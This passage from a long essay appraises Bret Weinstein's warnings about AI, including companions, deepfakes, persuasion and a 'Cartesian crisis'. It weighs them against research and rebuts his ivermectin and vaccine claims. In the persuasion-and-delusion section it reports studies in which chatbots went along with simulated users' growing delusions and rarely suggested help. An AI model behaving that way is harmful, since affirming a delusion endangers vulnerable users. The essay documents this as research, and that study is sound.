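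Weinstein's own biology also implies that people can't have evolved to need a paid job, since hunter-gatherers had no employers and such jobs are recent by his standards. People plausibly do need others to depend on them, and raising children or looking after a sick parent meets that need without a wage. Speakers at *Why UBI won't save us from AI and what might*, an October 2025 panel with the charity GiveDirectly, discussed "predistribution", which would give people AI tools and capital of their own. This would fit Weinstein's theory better than a monthly cheque, because people would have something to do with what they owned.

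### Birth control and pornography

Birth control is Weinstein's favourite example of a benefit that backfires. He thinks it removed a principle that society had organised itself around. He told Maready that younger people see having children as something some people choose to do, but that continuing humanity and passing on wisdom is "sort of your obligation".

Economists have found evidence of both the benefit and the harm. In *The Power of the Pill*, Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz (2002) showed that when American states gave young single women access to the pill, more of them entered careers such as law and medicine, and they married later. In *An Analysis of Out-of-Wedlock Childbearing in the United States*, George Akerlof, Janet Yellen and Michael Katz (1996) described a possible mechanism for the harm. When sex carried a high risk of pregnancy, many women would agree to it only if the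 man promised to marry them if they became pregnant. Once contraception and legal abortion had reduced the risk for most women, those who still wanted the promise had less power to insist on it. Marriages prompted by a pregnancy became much rarer, and more women raised children alone.

But that is far from wrecking civilisation's logic, as he puts it. American women had about seven children each in 1800 and just over two in the late 1930s, decades before the pill. South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023, while France, where contraception is just as easy to get, had a rate more than twice as high. The old arrangement also worked largely because women bore the consequences when it failed. Biology can explain why people want children without showing that they have a duty to have them.

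Birth control is also a poor example of hypernovelty, because people have had more than sixty years to adapt to the pill. The American divorce rate peaked around 1980 and has fallen a long way since, which suggests that they have adapted.

Weinstein ties his argument about pornography more closely to childhood. In the 2024 interview he called it an "unmitigated disaster" that pushes men towards a predatory attitude to sex and drives producers to ever more extreme material. He told Maready that a child's surroundings should supply what the child needs to know, not what the child wants to hear. Existing pornography caters to every taste, but somebody still has to make it for a market. An AI could tailor it to one adolescent whose desires are still forming, and so fix desires that would otherwise have changed.

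Nobody has tested that last idea, and doing so ethically would be hard. In *Adolescents and Pornography* (2016), Jochen Peter and Patti Valkenburg reviewed twenty years of research and found that teenagers who used pornography had more permissive attitudes to sex and more stereotyped beliefs about men and women, but they could not establish that pornography was the cause. Trends in behaviour don't look much like a rise in predatory sex either. The share of American high-school students who had ever had sex fell from 47% in 2013 to 32% in 2023. If screens have changed young people's sex lives, they seem to have made them lonelier, which is closer to his worry about companions.

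### AI companions

Weinstein fears that chatbots and humanoid robots will offer affection and sex without the trouble that another person brings. People would lose the practice they get from dealing with that trouble, and would come to prefer the machine. He told Maready that he never says please or thank you to an AI, so that he doesn't confuse himself into treating it as a person.

The largest randomized trial so far gives him some support. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, report it in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each of them a format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or on topics of their choice). On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the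 trial but spent less time with other people. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it.

The last finding got most of the attention and is the hardest to interpret. The researchers didn't assign people to heavy use, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so nobody can tell how much the averages would have changed without one. The randomized comparisons produced smaller and odder effects. For example, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less dependent.

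Other researchers have found clearer benefits. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching videos. Feeling heard by the chatbot explained much of the effect. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 of them said without prompting that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide or attempting it. The survey had no comparison group, and families have since sued chatbot companies over teenagers' suicides. Companion chatbots may help some desperate people and harm others.

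De Freitas and colleagues measured relief over minutes and days, whereas Weinstein is worried about what happens over a decade of growing up. The main question is whether companions replace other people or fill the hours when nobody else is there. In a 2025 survey by the charity Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, but 80% of those users spent more time with real friends than with AI companions. Weinstein's argument is much stronger for a fourteen-year-old who could be learning to make friends than for a widow who lives alone and may otherwise be watching television. There is almost no evidence about sex robots, because so few people own one.

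### His advice on skills and children

In the 2025 debate, Weinstein called this the age of generalists. He advised parents to teach children a broad set of tools and the ability to change direction, and to have them build rough versions of things and learn from what goes wrong. Masad and Priestley largely agreed, and Priestley also recommended chess, Brazilian jiu-jitsu and lemonade stands.

There is decent evidence for this. *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (Eric Hanushek and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds of education in eleven countries. Vocational training helped people find work when they were young, but later in life they were less likely to have a job than people with a general education, especially in countries that emphasise apprenticeships. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (David Deming and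 Kadeem Noray, 2020) found that American graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering start with a large pay advantage, which shrinks quickly as their skills go out of date. This study is one of the few to measure something like hypernovelty, and it predates ChatGPT.

But people still have to get a first job, and many jobs require formal qualifications. Ramírez and colleagues report that employers' demand for adaptability has risen fivefold since 2022, but also that about 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. A hospital, for example, will not let an uncertified generalist take X-rays, however gifted. Weinstein suggested in 2024 that people combine fields to make themselves hard to replace. This is sensible advice, but it is easier to follow for people who can afford to train twice.

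Weinstein recommends less novelty for younger children, above all less screen time, along with secure affection and challenges slightly beyond their reach. Jesper Schmidt-Persson and colleagues (2024) tested part of this with 89 Danish families. Half of the families cut leisure screen time to three hours a week or less for two weeks, and the parents then reported fewer behavioural problems, particularly trouble with emotions and with other children. However, the parents knew which group they were in, and the trial was too short to show effects over a whole childhood.

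By Weinstein's own theory, shielding children from AI has a drawback, because they would grow up in a world unlike the one they will live in as adults. Cowen says that an eighteen-year-old who waits until twenty-three to start using AI will be years behind. Maready suggested a way around this problem, telling Weinstein that AI strengthens people who have already learned to think for themselves and sets back those who start using it before then.

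Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied a question close to that one in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A second group, whose chatbot gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, did even better in practice and about as well in the exam as students who had practised without a chatbot. The harm therefore depended on how the tool worked, which parents can't easily judge. This favours Weinstein's rule of keeping children away from untested technology, which companies have rarely followed. Character.AI, which runs one of the most popular companion services, barred under-eighteens from open-ended conversations in November 2025,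 about three years after it opened to the public.

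## Knowing what is real

Weinstein uses the term "Cartesian crisis" for the point at which people can no longer establish which of their beliefs are true. It is one of the three AI hazards he calls guaranteed. He told Maready on the DarkHorse Podcast that people aren't frightened enough of it because it sounds merely confusing, when he expects it to be paralysing.

### From Descartes to deepfakes

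René Descartes began his *Meditations* of 1641 by noticing how many falsehoods he had accepted as a child, and resolved to doubt whatever he could. In an August 2024 interview on The Diary of a CEO, *The Professor Banned From Speaking Out*, Weinstein drew on Descartes's alarm at never having tested most of what he believed. Nobody has tested most of what they believe. A woman who believes that Antarctica is cold and that penicillin kills bacteria has probably checked neither, and relies on other people's testimony, on records, and on institutions such as universities and newspapers that are supposed to catch mistakes.

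Weinstein thinks those institutions were failing before AI arrived. He said in the same interview that most large ones have collapsed or now do the opposite of their job, and he blamed perverse incentives and political pressure. AI also undermines the records by making convincing fakes easy to make. He asked Maready what "evidentiary value" a video will have once nobody can tell whether a camera or a computer made it. He expects people to become cynical and stop acting even in their own interest, and he thinks a society that can't agree on facts can't govern itself.

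The philosopher Regina Rini developed a similar worry in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020). Recordings inform people and also discourage witnesses from lying. A politician who might be on tape has a reason not to lie about what she said, and she loses that reason if she can dismiss any tape as a fake. But nobody had recordings before the nineteenth century, and courts still tried thieves, and merchants still traded across oceans. People asked who was speaking, whether that person had lied before, and whether anyone independent agreed. Going back to those habits would be slow and expensive, but people could still act.

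People also do not need the certainty Descartes wanted. Michael Shermer, who founded *Skeptic* magazine, told Weinstein on the DarkHorse Podcast in January 2026 that a scientific truth is a claim with enough evidence to deserve provisional acceptance.

Weinstein's claim about failing institutions is harder to test, because his argument depends on their work having got worse, and trust can fall without any change in the quality of that work. Americans do trust institutions less. Gallup found that 28% trusted the mass media at least a fair amount in 2025, down from 68% in 1972. Scientists have done better. The Pew Research Center found that 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in them in October 2024, down from 87% in April 2020.

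### Language as a way in

Weinstein gave his evolutionary explanation to Thought Economics in 2021. Language lets people solve problems together, he said, but it also lets one person put an idea into another's head for the sender's benefit. He calls such ideas "malware". His example is advertising, which makes people feel insecure and then sells them a cure. He said such conflicts of interest exist even within families, but small societies kept them manageable. Now that people deal with enormous numbers of strangers, he considers the problem "effectively unsolvable". He was already worried about deepfakes and fake accounts that steer public conversation.

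AI goes further because it produces the language itself. In the 2024 interview, he argued that nothing in human evolution prepared people for a rival that could tell stories better than they can.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier sees people as less defenceless than Weinstein does. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that listeners who believed everything would have lost out to those who didn't, so evolution should have made people wary, and that most propaganda and advertising persuades very few people. Weinstein could accept this and reply that the wariness depends on clues that AI removes. A villager could judge a pedlar by his reputation and by whether he seemed to know his goods, but a chatbot sounds equally knowledgeable about everything.

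Weinstein illustrated this point to Maready with Cyrano de Bergerac, the ugly poet in Edmond Rostand's play who supplies the words a handsome man uses to court the woman they both love. He said that people with no insight will soon make insightful remarks. He predicted that audiences will respond by valuing whatever AI can't prepare in advance, such as a comedian's unscripted exchanges with the crowd. This is plausible, but those audiences would be adapting quickly, which he says people can't do.

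### Whether people can spot the fakes

The evidence on detection mostly supports him. *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes*, by Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024), combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants in all. People were right 55.5% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025), found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a clone as artificial only about 60% of the time. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 4,600 people to judge whether a person or an AI had written profiles of the kind found on dating and job sites. They were right 50% to 52% of the time.

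Criminals have used deepfakes to commit fraud. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a suspicious email about a secret transaction. He then joined a video call on which everyone else was a deepfake made to look like a colleague. The call reassured him, and he transferred about $25 million.

But practice can help a great deal. Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025) asked five people who often used ChatGPT for writing to judge which of 300 articles AI had written. The majority verdict was wrong about only one article, even though the researchers had disguised some of the AI text. The five had taught themselves within about two years of ChatGPT's release. The group is tiny, and its skill may not work on text from better models or carry over to video, but its members kept up with a new technology within a single generation.

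People also rarely have to judge a video by its appearance alone, since they can ask who posted it and whether anyone else has confirmed it. This may be one reason the 2024 elections went better than many had feared. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) reviewed 78 political deepfakes from that year's elections worldwide. Half weren't meant to deceive anyone, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election-related misinformation its fact-checkers identified. These counts show that cheap fakes aren't enough to produce a collapse, but they are weak evidence about the next election because they leave out any fakes that nobody caught and the tools have since improved.

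Some research has also tested Weinstein's prediction of cynicism. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2025) ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation regained some support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. Video was therefore still effective as evidence, at least between 2020 and 2022, when the researchers collected the data.

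Filipe Campante and colleagues (2025) found something more encouraging when they had some readers of the German daily *Süddeutsche Zeitung* try to tell real photographs from AI-made ones. The readers came away trusting the news less, including that paper, but they visited its website more often over the following days and were less likely to have cancelled their subscriptions five months later. This suggests that the doubt did not paralyse them, and that a source that checks its pictures becomes more valuable when fakes are common.

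### Persuasion and delusion

A chatbot can change people's minds even when they know it is a chatbot, whereas a fake has to fool them about its origin. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot about the 2024 presidential election before they voted. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The effect was about 10 points in similar experiments in Canada and Poland.

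Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested what makes a chatbot persuasive, using 19 models, 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, mattered little. Training the models to persuade and telling them to pack in facts and evidence mattered much more, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Participants in both studies were volunteers who sat through the conversation, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

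The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to each person's reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims true. Few people have a friend with the patience or knowledge to do the same, so this is a serious problem for a theory in which AI can only make the truth harder to find.

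But Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that GPT-4o could raise or lower belief in conspiracy theories by about the same amount, depending on which side they told it to argue. That fits Weinstein's view of AI as an amplifier of whatever people are already doing. It also means the outcome depends on who instructs the models and what rules apply, both of which people can change.

Delusions are a different danger because nobody has to intend them. Weinstein told Maready that he had heard anecdotes about users who got into a feedback loop with a chatbot and lost touch with reality. He suspected that intelligent narcissists would succumb first, since an AI could flatter them in exactly the right way. Psychiatrists have since described such cases, including some in patients with no history of psychosis.

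Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism on eight models, using 16 scripted conversations in which a simulated user became steadily more delusional. The models often went along with the delusion and suggested getting help in only about a third of the places where they should have. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users at the time, that was about 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill anyway, because psychosis is at least that common in the general population, so the figure doesn't measure how many people chatbots have harmed. Chatbots can evidently reinforce a delusion, but nobody knows how often they start one.

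### His own record on Covid-19

Critics can fairly object that Weinstein has added to the confusion he describes. In the 2024 interview *The Professor Banned From Speaking Out*, he treated the pandemic as his main case of institutional failure. He said that almost everything the public heard about Covid-19 was wrong and that the authorities had suppressed effective drugs. He maintained that ivermectin works very well if patients take it early, in a large enough dose and with fat.

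Large trials have not found this. Hayward, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Ivermectin for COVID-19 in adults in the community (PRINCIPLE)*, compared 2,157 British patients who received ivermectin with 3,256 who received usual care alone. Those on ivermectin said they had recovered about two days sooner, but they knew they were taking it, which can affect how people report their symptoms. They were just as likely as the others to go into hospital or die. The American ACTIV-6 trial avoided this problem with self-reported recovery by giving half its patients a placebo. *Ivermectin for Treatment of Mild-to-Moderate COVID-19 in the Outpatient Setting* (Naggie, 2022) describes its first stage, with 1,591 people who had been ill for no more than a week. A later stage used a higher dose for six days. Hayward and colleagues note that neither stage found a meaningful benefit.

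A small benefit from ivermectin remains possible. Medical Brief reported that in the Brazilian TOGETHER trial, 14.7% of patients on ivermectin needed hospital or emergency care, compared with 16.3% on placebo, a difference that chance could explain. *An evidence double standard for pharmacological versus non-pharmacological interventions* notes that most trials were too small to detect a reduction in hospital admissions or deaths of less than 30 to 50%. The *Pan-American Guidelines for the treatment of SARS-CoV-2/COVID-19* pooled three trials with 3,425 patients and found no difference in deaths and a two-point difference in hospital admissions of borderline statistical significance.

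Weinstein could also correctly object that the British trial didn't test his advice about fat, because patients in the trial were told not to eat for two hours before or after a dose. But that leaves him with only a testable possibility, and he had promised near-perfect protection.

His claims about vaccines are further from the evidence. In January 2024 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he had seen a "credible estimate of something like 17 million deaths globally", according to a transcript published by Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2024). He had just said the subject was outside his expertise. The estimate came from Denis Rancourt, a former physics professor who had blamed the vaccines for surges in deaths during the pandemic. About 5.6 billion people have had a Covid-19 vaccine, so the estimate would mean roughly one death for every 330 people vaccinated.

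French researchers have since followed 28 million adults under 60 for four years in *COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination and 4-Year All-Cause Mortality Among Adults* (2025). Gavi's *Massive four-year study finds no increase in deaths* reports that 0.4% of the 22.8 million vaccinated people died, against 0.6% of the 5.9 million unvaccinated. After adjusting for age, health and income, the researchers estimated that the vaccinated group's risk of death was 25% lower. The vaccines probably don't explain the whole difference. EPI-PHARE (2025), the French agency behind the study, reports that vaccinated people were less likely to die of any cause, which suggests that they were healthier or more careful to begin with. The study also leaves out the elderly, but its results are very hard to reconcile with killing on the scale Weinstein described. The mRNA vaccines do cause rare cases of heart inflammation,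 mostly in young men, and regulators have said so since 2021.

None of this refutes what he says about AI, since voice clones fool people whether or not ivermectin works. But it does weaken his claim that institutions had already failed, because he relies heavily on the pandemic to support it. Health authorities did make mistakes. For example, the World Health Organization insisted in March 2020 that the virus was not airborne. Weinstein and Heying argue in *Normalizing Normativity* that such failures have led people to question everything science has concluded. They have a point, but false claims about vaccines from people with doctorates in biology have the same effect. UnHerd describes how he lost friends and his podcast's YouTube income because of his views. This may have strengthened his belief that institutions punish dissent, but it has no bearing on whether ivermectin works.

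The ivermectin affair is also a small example of a Cartesian crisis, and it ended better than his theory would suggest. One of the most influential early studies, from Egypt, appeared to show that the drug prevented about 90% of deaths. In July 2021 Jack Lawrence, a student in London, found that its data included duplicated patients and people who had died before the study began, and the website hosting the study withdrew it. Larger trials then answered the main question of whether the drug worked. AI had no part in the false evidence, and ordinary scientific checking exposed it, though too late for many people who had believed it.

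### Someone to check with

Weinstein told Thought Economics that everyone needs at least one strong relationship that doesn't depend on digital media, with somebody who will say what they think and offer "a reality check" when everything on the screen is bewildering. This is good advice against several of the dangers above. The Arup employee could have walked down the corridor or rung a colleague on a number he already had. A friend who visits may notice, well before a doctor would, that someone has stopped sleeping and talks only about what a chatbot has revealed to him.

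A friend is much less help with questions that neither person can check. Two people can't find out on their own whether a vaccine is safe, however honest they are, because that takes records on millions of people. Friends also tend to share each other's mistakes. Throughout, Weinstein and Heying have had the kind of relationship he recommends, and she shared his views on ivermectin.

Withdrawing from the internet can also leave people less aware of events. In StationLM's *Why Even Try?* (April 2026), Weinstein described friends who had left social media and were in good mental health years later, but seemed confused about what was going on in the world. Hunt Allcott and colleagues found much the same in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), after paying a random group of American Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left became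 slightly happier and less politically polarised, but knew less about the news.

So people still need editors, and in the same episode Weinstein called for a properly funded newspaper that puts the truth first. He thinks it would certainly succeed commercially, but that something always turns such ventures ideological. Heying suggested that the *Epoch Times* comes close. Practitioners of the Falun Gong spiritual movement founded that paper, and it has published false claims about vaccines and the 2020 American election, so even two people who often think about this problem have trouble choosing a source.

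The people who most need the remedy also have the hardest time finding it. In a 2021 survey by the Survey Center on American Life, 12% of Americans said they had no close friends, up from 3% in 1990.
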